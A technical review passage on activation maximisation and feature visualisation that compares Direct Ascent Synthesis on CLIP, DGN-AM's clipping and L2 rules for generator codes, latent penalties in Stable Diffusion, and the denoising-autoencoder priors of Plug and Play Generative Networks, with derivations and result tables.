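Images optimised for a robust network can still reveal the network's faults. Santurkar and her co-authors trained one classifier to tell horses from zebras, limiting the largest change to any single value rather than the L2 length of the whole change. When they used it to turn zebras into horses, the results were implausible, apparently because the classifier associated horses with blue sky. Such results are useful for studying the classifier, even though they fail as image edits.

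### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, kept the ordinary network and changed the search. They used CLIP, which turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers, called embeddings. The search adjusts the image until its embedding points in nearly the same direction as the caption's, so it optimises for a direction in CLIP's output rather than for a single neuron.

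They build the image as a sum of layers at different resolutions:

x = Σ_r U_r(P_r)

P_r is an image of r by r pixels, where r ranges from 1 to 224, and U_r enlarges it to full size. The search adjusts all the layers at once, with random shifts and added noise to make the result more stable.

Like the Fourier coordinates, the layers change how fast different patterns grow. A plain gradient step on all of them changes the full image by

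ε2 · Σ_r U_r · U_rᵀ · g

so patterns that several layers can produce grow faster. Take the two-pixel neuron again, with one layer that sets both pixels together and another that sets each separately. The sum multiplies the low-frequency part of the gradient by 3 and leaves the high-frequency part alone. The original parts of 1 and 3 become 3 and 3, and the two patterns grow equally fast. In a real image the effect is much larger, since the single pixel of the coarsest layer controls all 50,176 pixels at once.

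The finest layer alone can produce any picture, so the noisy solutions still exist. Fort and Whitaker nevertheless obtained recognisable images whose power falls with frequency as 1/f², as in photographs. They don't yet have a theory of why the method works, and it fails on some versions of CLIP.

Salvatore and colleagues ran an ordinary pixel search on CLIP with only range clipping, and every result looked like noise. Yet the images matched their captions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6, about twice the typical figure for photographs with simple captions. The search worked as well for a caption of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". So an ordinary CLIP model gives high scores to both noise and recognisable images, and the coordinates used for the search largely determine which kind the search finds.

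A recognisable image may still be unrealistic. *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder* (D’Orazio, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 10,000 captions. They include the pixel search from *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024), which uses random transformations and regularisers; CLIPAG, an adversarially fine-tuned version of CLIP; and the retrained model from *Text-to-Image Generation via Energy-Based CLIP*, which combines adversarial training with training to generate images.

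| Method | CLIP's weights | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pixel search | Ordinary | 140.1 | 4.8 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, one CLIP model | Ordinary | 161.8 | 5.7 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, three CLIP models | Ordinary | 121.6 | 8.36 |
| D’Orazio and colleagues | Ordinary | 72.5 | 9.5 |
| CLIPAG | Retrained | 42.3 | 18.7 |
| Energy-based CLIP, same size | Retrained | 68.3 | – |
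| Energy-based CLIP, larger | Retrained | 23.4 | – |

With a single CLIP model, Direct Ascent Synthesis has a worse FID than the earlier pixel search but a slightly better Inception score. Using three models improves both scores, but the image then shows what the three have in common, so it is less useful for studying any one of them.

D'Orazio and colleagues get better scores without changing CLIP, but they rely on real photographs. Their search adjusts a small network that turns pixel positions into colours. The search starts from a blurred photograph with a similar caption, and a second term in the objective pulls the result towards the embeddings of similar photographs.

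## Why clip the input code of an image generator?

Most of the methods so far adjust the pixels, or coordinates that a fixed formula turns into pixels. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen and colleagues instead searched over the input of a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers (the code) into a realistic image. They called this deep generator network activation maximisation (DGN-AM).

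DGN-AM combines a generator that learned from photographs what images look like with a hand-written rule for the generator's input code. The rule uses the same L2 penalty and range clipping that others had applied to pixels. The code needs a rule because the generator had only received the codes of real photographs, and a search that just follows the neuron's gradient can reach codes that no photograph produces.

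### Training a generator to reverse a classifier

The codes come from CaffeNet, a classifier nearly identical to AlexNet. It has five convolutional layers, which preserve information about where things are in the image, followed by three fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from the whole layer below. The first fully connected layer, fc6, has 4,096 neurons. For an image x, their activations, with negative values set to zero, are the code h = E(x), where E is the part of CaffeNet up to fc6. The generator G's task is to rebuild x from h.

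Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, trained G on ImageNet photographs to minimise

λ_img · ‖G(h) − x‖² + λ_feat · ‖C(G(h)) − C(x)‖² − λ_adv · log D(G(h))

The first term compares the pixels of the rebuilt image with those of the photograph. The second compares their features, computed by C, the convolutional part of a trained classifier. The third uses a discriminator D, a network that learns alongside G to tell photographs from generated images. D(G(h)) is its estimate of the probability that the rebuilt image is real.

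Comparing only pixels favours blurry images. If G draws black and white stripes one stripe-width out of place, every pixel is wrong, and a plain grey patch would have half the error. When the code doesn't fix the exact position of a detail, G does best by drawing an average of the possibilities. Comparing features avoids this blur, but many unnatural images have the same features as a photograph, which is also the problem with unrestricted activation maximisation.

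Dosovitskiy and Brox removed the terms one at a time. Without the adversarial term, the images were very noisy. Without the feature term, they were sharp, but the objects were not the ones in the original photograph. Removing the pixel term did the least damage. It caused artefacts at the borders and made training less stable.

### Searching over codes instead of pixels

Nguyen and colleagues took these generators as they were, fixed all the weights, and looked for

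h* = arg max [a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖]

At each step, the algorithm runs the code through G, feeds the resulting image to the target network, and backpropagates from the chosen neuron through both networks to the code. As with the earlier change of coordinates, x = Pz, a small step on the code moves the image by roughly

ε2 · J · Jᵀ · ∂a/∂x

where J, the matrix of derivatives of the image's colour values with respect to the code values, takes the place of P. P was invertible, so every noisy image was still reachable, but J has only 4,096 columns for the image's 154,587 values. From any given code, the image can therefore move in at most 4,096 independent directions, or 2.6% of the total. These directions mostly correspond to the ways in which the generator's training images differed, so one step changes many pixels together and static is largely out of reach.

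The target network doesn't have to be CaffeNet. With the same generator, the method worked well on an AlexNet that classifies places, but the images were worse for GoogLeNet and worse again for ResNet-50. Nguyen and colleagues suspect the cause is either that these two networks differ from CaffeNet in architecture or that they are deeper, which may weaken the gradient.

### The rule for each code value

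G never received a negative code value in training, because fc6 doesn't produce any. It also never received a value far above those that photographs produce. G was therefore not trained to handle such inputs, and a(G(h)) includes no penalty for them.

Nguyen and colleagues ran the ImageNet validation photographs through E and measured the standard deviation σ of each of its 4,096 output units. When optimising a code, they clipped each unit's value to [0, 3σ], using that unit's own σ. Read literally, this range ends three standard deviations above zero, not above the unit's mean. They also used a small L2 penalty, with λ = 0.005.

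Suppose one unit has σ = 8, so its range is [0, 24], and its current value is 23. The code's L2 norm is 800, and the derivative of the neuron's activation with respect to this unit is 0.2. With a step size of 10, the activation gradient raises the unit by 2. The derivative of the penalty λ‖h‖ with respect to the unit is λ · 23/800, or about 0.00014, so the penalty lowers the unit by only 0.0014. The new value is 24.9986, which clipping reduces to 24. If another unit were at 0.5 and the activation gradient lowered it by 2, clipping would raise the result from −1.5 to 0.

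The norm in this penalty is not squared. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, however, Nguyen and colleagues describe the same method as ordinary L2 decay. The two rules are quite different. The gradient of λ‖h‖ is λh/‖h‖, which has length 0.005 however long the code is, whereas decay pulls harder on longer codes. For the same unit and the same λ, the possible readings give:

| Rule | Amount removed | Value before clipping | Value after clipping |
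|---|---|---|---|
| λ‖h‖, as written in 2016 | 0.0014 | 24.9986 | 24 |
| Decay, (1 − λ)h | 0.115 | 24.885 | 24 |
| λ‖h‖², the usual L2 penalty | 2.3 | 22.7 | 22.7 |

The squared penalty's gradient is 1,600 times as large as the unsquared one's here, because the ratio between them is 2‖h‖. Under the rule as written, a search that never reaches a clipping limit stops only where the neuron's own gradient has shrunk to length 0.005. Anyone reproducing the method with λ = 0.005 therefore needs to know which formula that value is meant for.

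### How good is the evidence for clipping?

Nguyen and colleagues report that clipping "substantially improves the image quality", but they don't compare images made with and without it, or report results for clipping alone, the L2 penalty alone, or neither. They chose the penalty's weight, the number of steps and the learning rate by trying random combinations and keeping those that gave the best-looking images. Choosing by the neuron's activation would not have worked, because they found no correlation between how strongly an image excited a neuron and how recognisable the image was.

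For *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen and colleagues later reproduced DGN-AM with no decay and with noise of about 10⁻¹⁷, and got "qualitatively the same result". The L2 penalty therefore probably contributes little, though this evidence is indirect. Their description of the run doesn't mention clipping, so it is unclear whether the result depended on clipping or whether the generator needed neither clipping nor the penalty.

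The later accounts also differ on what the prior on codes was. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* describes it as a Gaussian and doesn't mention clipping, while the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists both clipping and L2 regularisation as the hand-designed p(h) that keeps the code in a "realistic" range. Clipping is a sensible precaution given how G was trained, but only one sentence gives direct evidence for it.

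The choice of layer has better support, because Nguyen and colleagues show images from four generators, each with its own best settings. Codes from the third and fifth convolutional layers gave repeated fragments, while codes from the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7 gave much more coherent objects. The images from fc6 looked best.

This is the reverse of the ranking for rebuilding photographs. Dosovitskiy and Brox measured a pixel error of 43% when rebuilding from the fifth convolutional layer and 55% from fc6, where a randomly chosen photograph scores 100%. Convolutional codes keep more detail, which helps when the code comes from a photograph and all its parts are already consistent. A search has to construct the code from scratch. In the fifth layer, this means adjusting 256 values at each position in a 6 by 6 grid, with nothing to determine whether the picture should contain one robin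 or four, whereas a single fc6 value can affect the whole image.

Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that convolutional codes are harder to search because they are longer. The fifth layer's code has 9,216 values and the third layer's has 64,896. But length can't explain why fc6 did better than fc7, since both codes have 4,096 values.

### What separate limits leave out

Clipping limits each code value separately, so it doesn't account for which values occur together. Suppose one unit responds to feathers and another to wheels. Each ranges from 0 to 24 across photographs, but the two are almost never high at once. Clipping still allows the code (24, 24), for which G has no training example.

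With thousands of units, such gaps take up almost the whole box. If the 4,096 units formed 2,048 separate pairs, and photographs left only a quarter of each pair's square empty, the codes of photographs would be confined to about one part in 10²⁵⁶ of the box's volume. Real units don't divide into separate pairs, but any widespread dependence between them has a similar effect. An L2 penalty doesn't help, because ‖h‖² also adds up a separate contribution from each value.

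Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, tested random codes in which each value was plausible on its own. They recorded how each unit's values were distributed over 4,096 photographs, then drew each unit's value separately from its own distribution, while keeping the usual share of zeros. This is stricter than clipping, which limits only the range. The resulting images had low contrast, and Dosovitskiy and Brox suggest this may be because independent draws lose the interactions between features. Doubling every value restored the contrast but changed little else. Codes for the fifth convolutional layer produced something like abstract art, while those for the fully connected layers produced somewhat realistic images.

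Their generator was an older one, trained only to match pixels, so some of the vagueness comes from its tendency to blur. And DGN-AM follows the neuron's gradient instead of drawing codes at random. The gradient, unlike clipping, can push the code towards combinations that belong together, because the classifier learned from photographs in which they appear together.

The same researchers found that the exact sizes of fc6 values matter surprisingly little. When they replaced every non-zero value in a photograph's code with the same positive number, keeping the code's length unchanged, the rebuilt image hardly changed. Setting a random half of the values to zero did much more damage. Nearly all the information about the image was in which units were active, so an upper limit on each unit should remove little that G needs. But the limit doesn't restrict which units the search activates, and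 that largely determines the picture.

Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that the generator can map some unrealistic codes back to realistic images. When they added large amounts of noise to fc6 codes, generated images from them and encoded the images again, much of the noise disappeared. Such correction would help to explain why such a crude rule was enough, and why removing the penalty made no visible difference.

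### When the distribution of codes is known

A reviewer of the paper by Nguyen and colleagues asked why they had not used a generator whose training fixes the distribution of its codes, which would have avoided "the heuristic clipping of the latent code". Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained one, a variational autoencoder. Its encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each code value, and the generator receives a random draw from that Gaussian. The training loss includes the extra term

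½ · (μ² + s² − log s²)

for each value. This is smallest when μ = 0 and s = 1, so it pulls the codes towards a standard Gaussian, in which all values are independent. They set the weight of this term by hand, so the match is only approximate.

Independence removes the problem with feathers and wheels, because every combination of ordinary values is ordinary. It also gives a natural limit on the code's length. As with the Gaussian over pixels, almost every sample has a length close to √d, where d is the number of values. For 4,096 values, √d is 64, and nearly all samples have lengths between 62 and 66.

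Clipping each value to [−3, 3] is a poor way to keep the code typical. A typical sample has about 11 values outside the interval, so clipping changes it only slightly. But clipping also allows a code with every value at 3 or −3, which has length 192, three times that of an ordinary sample. A search that pushes many values to their limits would end up near such a code. An L2 penalty has the opposite fault. It keeps pulling the code towards zero, which is the most probable single code but not a typical one.

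Fixing the code's length at √d avoids both faults. *PULSE* (2020), a method for sharpening low-resolution photographs of faces, searches a face generator's codes on a sphere of radius √d for one whose face matches the blurry photograph when shrunk to the same size. Erhan and colleagues also fixed the norm, but of pixels; here the fixed norm matches that of the codes the generator received in training. The sphere still includes some atypical codes, such as one with a single value of 64 and zeros everywhere else. Such codes cover a tiny part of the sphere, but a strong enough gradient could lead to one.

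A code of typical length, near √d, doesn't always give the best-looking image. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to generate images by competing against a discriminator, usually start from standard Gaussian codes. The truncation trick, introduced with BigGAN, redraws any code value whose magnitude exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold improves individual images but reduces variety. At a threshold of 0.5, the remaining values have a standard deviation of about 0.28, so the code's length falls to about 28% of √d. Some versions of BigGAN, however, produced oversaturated images from truncated codes.

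Truncation redraws values that fall outside the limits instead of moving them to the nearest limit, so truncated codes don't pile up at the limits as clipped ones do. Truncation applies to random sampling; a gradient search would need a projection or a penalty instead.

None of this transfers directly to fc6, whose values are non-negative, dependent on one another and of different sizes. Fixing a code's length at the average for real codes would still not separate a sensible combination of units from a meaningless one. That requires a model trained on the codes themselves, which Nguyen and colleagues planned as their next step.

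### Penalties on the latents of a diffusion model

Work on diffusion models has revived these limits for a different kind of code. In their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Szokalski and Modrzejewski optimised the compressed picture, or latent, z, which a decoder then turns into pixels. Besides the range penalty described earlier, they added a moment penalty:

R(z) = |mean(z)| + |√var(z) − 1|

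This keeps the mean of the values near 0 and their standard deviation near 1, as in a standard Gaussian. It also softly enforces the constraint in *PULSE*, because ‖z‖² equals d times (mean² + variance). If the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, the length of z is exactly √d.

In DGN-AM, the target neuron responds to the generated image, so every gradient step passes through the generator G. In Stable Diffusion, the layers under study take the latent itself as input, and the decoder only produces the final picture for a person to look at. A latent outside the usual range can therefore excite the feature and still decode into an overexposed picture. Backpropagating through the image autoencoder would have made the search about ten times slower and added more checkerboard patterns to the gradient.

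Szokalski and Modrzejewski tried weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 5 for each penalty on six single channels of one layer and on six features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from that layer. They ran every setting with and without the noise that the diffusion model normally takes, and judged the pictures by eye.

| Penalty | Single channels | Sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.5 was best for three of six; two were as good or better without it | 0.5 was best for three of six, and for two more in one noise condition |
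| Moment | No consistent benefit | Some penalty helped four of six |
| Final weights (range, moment) | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

For the single channels, a light range penalty mostly improved the colour balance and reduced extreme highlights, while heavier weights turned the pictures grey. For one autoencoder feature, the penalties changed the apparent subject from a muddy, crowd-like texture to cables, which also appeared in the training images that excited the feature. The moment penalty had this effect with or without noise, but the range penalty had it only without noise. Szokalski and Modrzejewski suggest that the penalties helped the search escape a poor local peak. Stronger random shifts, rotations and scaling also produced the cables, so the effect isn't specific to limits on the latent.

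Neither penalty depends on how the values are arranged, and the same is true of the limits on pixel values. Gaussian noise satisfies both penalties almost perfectly. Its range penalty averages about 0.0004, and its mean and standard deviation are close to the targets. This suggests that the penalties could not replace the plausible starting picture that the method needed, but the researchers chose the starting picture before tuning the penalties and did not test this.

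Even with the final settings, the search reached activations far above the normal range. One channel normally reached 3 to 5, but its optimised latent raised it to 14.3, and the picture was a mixture of eyes, paws, feathers and fur. An autoencoder feature that normally peaked at 3 to 4 reached 10.6, yet its pictures clearly showed diagonal strokes, matching the layout of the images that activated it most. Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute the first picture's mixture to the channel responding to several unrelated things, a problem that limits on the latent do not address.

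## Does a denoising autoencoder do better than clipping and L2?

Clipping and L2 penalties limit each code value separately, so they can't rule out combinations of values that no photograph produces. A denoising autoencoder (DAE), a network trained to recover a clean input from a noisy copy, could in principle rule them out, because its corrections point towards more probable inputs. But in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, a standard DAE trained on codes gave much the same images as DGN-AM, the generator search without a learned prior on codes. They got better images with a different autoencoder, which they made by joining the generator to the classifier layers that produce its codes.

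### Why a denoiser supplies a prior

To train a DAE, a researcher takes a clean example x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to get a noisy copy u, and adjusts the network R to minimise the average of ‖R(u) − x‖². Many clean examples could have produced the same u. The guess with the lowest average squared error is their mean, weighted by how likely each one is:

R(u) = ∫ x · p(x) · g(u − x) dx / ∫ p(x) · g(u − x) dx

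Here p is the density of the clean data and g is the density of the noise. The denominator is the density of the noisy data, p_σ(u), which is p blurred by the noise. Differentiating g(u − x) with respect to u multiplies it by (x − u)/σ², so differentiating the whole denominator gives

∂p_σ(u)/∂u = p_σ(u) · (R(u) − u)/σ²

Dividing both sides by p_σ(u) leaves

(R(u) − u)/σ² = ∂log p_σ(u)/∂u

The right-hand side is the score of the blurred density, the direction in which its log probability rises fastest. A perfect denoiser's correction, divided by the noise variance, therefore equals that score. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved that as σ shrinks to zero, the same quantity approaches the score of the clean density p. Their proof holds for any network architecture that is flexible enough, given enough examples. They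 found the result surprising because training uses only samples from p, not p itself.

A DAE doesn't give the value of p(x), but the update with three step weights needs only the gradient of its logarithm. Nguyen and colleagues therefore put the correction straight into the update:

x(t+1) = x(t) + ε1 · (R(x(t)) − x(t)) + ε2 · ∂log p(y|x(t))/∂x(t) + N(0, ε3²)

The factor 1/σ² disappears into ε1.

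### One cluster of data

Suppose every value in the data is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s². Adding noise raises the variance to s² + σ², and the best denoiser shrinks each noisy value to undo this:

R(u) = u · s²/(s² + σ²)

(R(u) − u)/σ² = −u/(s² + σ²)

This is L2 decay, which shrinks every value by the fraction θ = ε1 · σ²/(s² + σ²) in each update. The noise makes the pull slightly weaker than the true score, −u/s², by about 1% when s = 10 and σ = 1. For data of this kind, a DAE would learn the same rule that researchers had been writing by hand, and would add only a width taken from the data.

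### Two clusters of data

Now suppose that half the values lie around −10 and half around 10, each cluster with a standard deviation of 1, and that the DAE trains with σ = 1. The best denoiser's pull is

(R(u) − u)/σ² = (10 · tanh(5u) − u)/2

where tanh(5u) is very close to 1 for positive u and −1 for negative u, except near zero. For comparison, take the single Gaussian with the same mean and variance as this data, blurred by the same noise. Its pull is −u/102.

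| Current value | Denoised value | Denoiser's pull | L2 pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | +3 | −0.04 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 12 | 11 | −1 | −0.12 |

At 4, the denoiser pulls up towards the cluster at 10, while L2 pulls down towards 0, where there is almost no data. The blurred density at 0 is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ times its value at the centre of a cluster. L2 also pulls on a value of exactly 10, even though no value is more typical. Changing the strength of the L2 penalty changes the size of these pulls but not their direction. Range clipping to [−13, 13] would not change any of the four values.

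The denoiser makes no correction at 0 either, even though 0 is the least probable point between the clusters. *Representation Learning* (2012) notes that the score can be zero at a low point of the density as well as at a peak. A small correction therefore doesn't prove that an input is realistic. But a search is unlikely to stay at such a low point, because the denoiser amplifies any small move away from it.

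### How much noise to train with

The example works only if the training noise is small compared with the gap between the clusters. Once σ passes about 10, the two blurred clusters merge into a single hump centred on 0, and the denoiser pulls towards the empty middle just as L2 does.

Too little noise is also a problem, because the DAE then never receives examples far from the data, and its corrections there can be arbitrary. Alain and Bengio trained a DAE on points along a spiral in two dimensions, and near the spiral its corrections pointed to the closest arm. In a run that trained badly, some corrections further away pointed towards places with no data, which would act as false peaks in a search. For ten-dimensional data with values between about −1.5 and 1.5, they found that σ = 0.1 worked well, although the DAE then seemed to model the data with the noise still added.

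This matters more in activation maximisation than in ordinary sampling, because the neuron's gradient keeps pushing the search away from the data, often into regions the DAE was not trained on.

### Four learned priors and a baseline

Nguyen and colleagues call their models Plug and Play Generative Networks (PPGNs) because a researcher can swap the target network without retraining the generator. PPGN-x adjusts pixels, and the versions with an h in their names adjust the generator's fc6 code.

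They compared the models by looking at long runs of the update, mostly for how realistic the images were and how well the run mixed, meaning how quickly it moved from one kind of image to another. A run for "planetarium" that mixes poorly shows nearly the same building for hundreds of steps instead of passing through many different ones.

| Model | Autoencoder behind the prior | Noise in its training (σ) | Weights on prior, neuron, noise | Result, judged by eye |
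|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x | Small convolutional DAE on pixels | 25.6 | (1, 10⁵, 25.6) | Blurry, mixes slowly |
| DGN-AM, as rerun | None | – | (0, 1, 10⁻¹⁷) | Better images, mixes poorly |
| PPGN-h | Seven-layer DAE on codes | 1 | (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻⁵) | Much like DGN-AM |
| Joint PPGN-h | Generator followed by encoder | 1 on pixels, 4 on pool5, 1 on codes | (10⁻⁵, 1), with the training noise | Mixes fastest |
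| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | Generator followed by encoder | None | (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻¹⁷) | Best images, mixes slightly slower |

Pool5 is the output of AlexNet's convolutional layers, just before fc6.

### A denoiser for pixels

PPGN-x tests the idea in its plainest form. Its DAE encodes an image only as far as AlexNet's first convolutional layer, then turns the result back into an image with three more layers. Nguyen and colleagues tried several amounts of training noise and chose σ = 25.6. (They describe this as 20% of the range of pixel values, although it is 10% of 256.)

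The images became blurrier as the run went on, and they changed only slightly over hundreds of steps. The prior's weight of 1 probably contributed to the blur. At that weight, x + (R(x) − x) equals R(x), so each update replaces the entire image with its denoised version before adding the class gradient and fresh noise. A denoiser blurs details it can't recover from the noisy image, as a generator trained only to match pixels does, and each update blurs the image again.

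The class gradient also had about 150 times as much influence, relative to the prior, as a correct sampler would give it. With noise of 25.6, the Langevin step would weight the correction by 0.5 and the class gradient by about 328. The weights used were 1 and 10⁵.

PPGN-x's results are weak evidence against learned priors on pixels in general, because its DAE was small and trained on only 25,000 batches of 64 images, little more than one pass through ImageNet. The best model's generator trained on a million batches. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a stronger autoencoder for pixels, which encodes an image to fc6 and rebuilds it with the generator. They report that it beat PPGN-x but not the joint model that searches over codes, and they show no images from it.

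### A denoiser for codes

PPGN-h keeps the generator from DGN-AM and adds a denoising autoencoder (DAE) for the code. The DAE has fully connected layers of 4,096, 2,048, 1,024, 500, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 units, so it compresses each code to 500 numbers and then reconstructs it. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on 100,000 batches with a noise level of σ = 1, about 10% of the average fc6 activation. They also tried larger networks and other noise levels, and found that these settings worked best.

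A DAE trained on codes seemed to be the kind of model needed to improve on clipping and L2, but it did not produce visibly better images than DGN-AM. Sampling with the DAE mixed faster than PPGN-x but no faster than DGN-AM, and the samples still lacked quality and variety.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the DAE modelled the codes poorly, because it is hard to learn the density of 4,096 numbers without other constraints on the model. Its training noise may also have been too small. Noise with σ = 1 moves a code of 4,096 values by about 64, whereas a real code has a length of at least 640 if its values average about 10. The DAE was therefore trained only on codes fairly close to real ones, and the neuron's gradient may have moved the search further away than that.

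The prior's small weight could be a third reason for the failure, but it can't be the only one, because the joint models use the same weights and get much better results. With σ = 1, the correction R(h) − h is itself an estimate of the score, so weights of 10⁻⁵ on the prior and 1 on the class gradient make the class gradient count 100,000 times as much.

### Sending the code through an image

The joint models replace the separate DAE with two networks that already exist. The generator G turns the code into an image, and the encoder E that produced its training codes turns that image back into a code:

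R(h) = E(G(h))

The prior's step is then ε1 · (E(G(h)) − h). It moves the code h slightly towards E(G(h)), the code of the image that the generator produces from h. If h came from a real photograph and the generator rebuilds the photograph well, E(G(h)) is close to h and the step is small.

In the earlier code, the feather unit and the wheel unit are both at 24, which clipping accepts. If the generator, which has never had to produce an image with both, produces a bird, the encoder might return 22 for feathers and 1 for wheels. The correction is then −2 for the feather unit and −23 for the wheel unit. The prior removes the wheels because they are lost when the code is turned into an image and encoded again.

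Nguyen and colleagues intended the image in the middle to make the problem easier, since the autoencoder can use what the generator has learned about realistic pictures. The generator's adversarial loss pushes each rebuilt image towards real ones. The reconstruction losses keep it close to the original and stop the generator from leaving out whole kinds of image. Nguyen and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation.

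Joint PPGN-h uses a generator retrained with noise on the pixels, the pool5 features and the codes, and with an added loss for recovering the clean code. The encoder's weights stayed fixed. This model mixed much faster than the earlier ones and gave better images. More noise made training unstable, and leaving out the pixel noise made no visible difference.

They then removed parts of the model to see which mattered. Without the adversarial loss, the generator's images were blurrier. Matching pool5 features gave better images than matching fc6 features or both. Changing the amount or placement of training noise did not give visibly better reconstructions than the original joint model. In the tests of the losses, they generated images from the codes of real photographs without running a search, so those tests evaluated the generator more than the prior.

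The version that produced the best images was trained without noise and without a loss on the codes, which left the same three losses used to train DGN-AM's generator. Nguyen and colleagues state that the learned prior is the only difference between this model and DGN-AM. The prior therefore required no separate training, but it added a pass through the encoder at each step.

Extra noise during sampling usually made this model's images worse and didn't reliably speed up mixing, so the noise level ε3 was set as low as 10⁻¹⁷.

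### From a stuck run to generic images

Nguyen and colleagues varied the prior's weight in the noiseless joint model and kept the other two weights at 1 and 10⁻¹⁷. They started each run from the code of a real photograph, with "planetarium" as the target.

With ε1 = 0, the run was the same as DGN-AM and didn't mix at all. With small positive weights, it moved from one planetarium to another. At the highest weight, the prior outweighed the class gradient, and the run moved between generic images that needn't show a planetarium. The instructions published with the code, Evolving AI Lab's *Plug and Play Generative Networks* (2016), show examples at three weights. The default is 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻³ the images have a "more abstract style", and at 10⁻¹ the class gradient has no effect on the search.

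It may seem odd that a weight of 10⁻⁵ has any effect when the neuron's weight is 1. The likely reason is that the class gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident. The log softmax gradient given earlier can be rearranged as

(1 − P) · (∂l_c/∂h − average of ∂l_j/∂h over the other classes)

where P is the probability of the chosen class and the average gives more weight to the more probable of the other classes. At 99.999% confidence, the first factor is 10⁻⁵, the same as the prior's weight. So the class gradient dominates until the image clearly belongs to the class, and after that the prior can change the picture. If the prior moves the code so far that confidence falls, the class gradient grows again and pulls it back.

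This also suggests why the run with no prior got stuck. Once the image activated the class neuron strongly, the only remaining force on the code was very weak, and nothing pushed the code towards an image of a different planetarium.

### What the scores show

Nguyen and colleagues compared the noiseless joint model with photographs and with AC-GAN, a generator trained to generate images of a requested class. Inception accuracy is the share of images that a separate classifier, Inception, assigns to the intended class. MS-SSIM measures how similar images of the same class are, so a lower value means more variety. The last column counts the classes whose images are more varied than those of ImageNet's least varied class.

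| Images | Size | Inception accuracy | Inception score | MS-SSIM | Sufficiently varied classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 256 × 256 | 76.1% | 210.4 ± 4.6 | 0.10 ± 0.06 | 999 of 1,000 |
| Noiseless joint model | 256 × 256 | 59.6% | 60.6 ± 1.6 | 0.23 ± 0.11 | 829 of 1,000 |
| Noiseless joint model, reduced | 128 × 128 | 54.8% | 47.7 ± 1.0 | 0.25 ± 0.11 | 770 of 1,000 |
| AC-GAN | 128 × 128 | 10.1% | – | – | 847 of 1,000 |

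The Inception scores aren't comparable with those reported earlier for robust classifiers, because photographs scored 331.9 in that experiment and 210.4 in this one.

Inception recognised most of the images although it played no part in making them. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the images are still well short of photographs on every measure. They also describe the model's variety as similar to AC-GAN's, citing 829 classes against 847, but those figures come from images of different sizes. At 128 by 128, the model's figure is 770 against AC-GAN's 847, so AC-GAN's images were more varied by this measure, although Inception recognised far fewer of them.

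### How strong is the comparison with DGN-AM?

The table shows that the joint model works, but it has no row for DGN-AM or for any search with clipping or L2, so we can't tell how much of the model's quality comes from the learned prior. DGN-AM uses the same kind of generator and might also have scored well.

The evidence that the prior helps therefore comes from looking at images. For the "cardoon" neuron, DGN-AM kept producing close-ups of a single thistle-like plant on a green background, much like the nine photographs that excite the neuron most. The joint model's images looked more like a random selection of cardoon photographs. This difference in variety appears across several classes and seems real. But for a researcher who wants to know what excites the neuron most, images that resemble the top nine photographs are not obviously a failure.

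The side-by-side runs are less fair to DGN-AM. They cover only two classes, "planetarium" and "kite", and the DGN-AM runs are the ones mentioned earlier, without the L2 penalty and possibly without clipping. The original method also used fewer steps and a step size that shrank over time. Nguyen and colleagues had tuned those settings for image quality, and they note that the original images look slightly better than those from the long runs. They couldn't have used the original settings to compare mixing, because those settings don't let a long run move between different images. Still, the mixing comparison is between a prior with a chosen weight and no prior at all, so it doesn't show how the prior compares with a well-tuned L2 penalty or clipping.

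Xu, Acuña and Duvenaud report some numbers for clipping in *Generating Class-conditional Images with Gradient-based Inference*. They used the generator and classifiers from DGN-AM with a standard Gaussian prior on the code, and compared gradient ascent with two samplers. One was the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, here with its test of each step, and the other was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the code a momentum that carries it further between tests. They measured realism as the average log probability of an image being real, according to the discriminator of another image generator.

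| Search | Clipping | Average log probability of being real |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Yes | −6.00 |
| Langevin | Yes | −5.53 |
| Langevin | No | −9.79 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | No | −7.96 |

Xu and colleagues observed that gradient ascent without clipping tends to give oversaturated, exaggerated images, but that clipping becomes unnecessary if the ascent runs for several thousand steps instead of the original 200. They judged this by eye, since the table has no score for gradient ascent without clipping. They also conclude that the samplers don't need clipping to produce realistic images, but adding it to the Langevin sampler raised the typical probability about seventyfold and reduced the number of steps required.

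The scores should be read with caution. The discriminator classified nearly all the images as fake, and even the best average score corresponds to a probability of only about 0.4% that an image is real. The Gaussian prior, with mean 0 and variance 1, is also a poor fit for fc6 codes, which are never negative and average about 10. Clipping may have helped partly by correcting for that. Even so, the experiment suggests that the simple limits in DGN-AM contributed more than the rerun without L2 implies, and that a fair test of the learned prior should include them.

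### Does a noiseless autoencoder still supply a prior?

The identity between denoising and the score requires an autoencoder trained to remove noise. The best model was trained without noise, and none of its losses measured how well it recovered codes. The formula (R(h) − h)/σ² is also undefined when σ is zero. So the proof doesn't guarantee that E(G(h)) − h points towards more probable codes.

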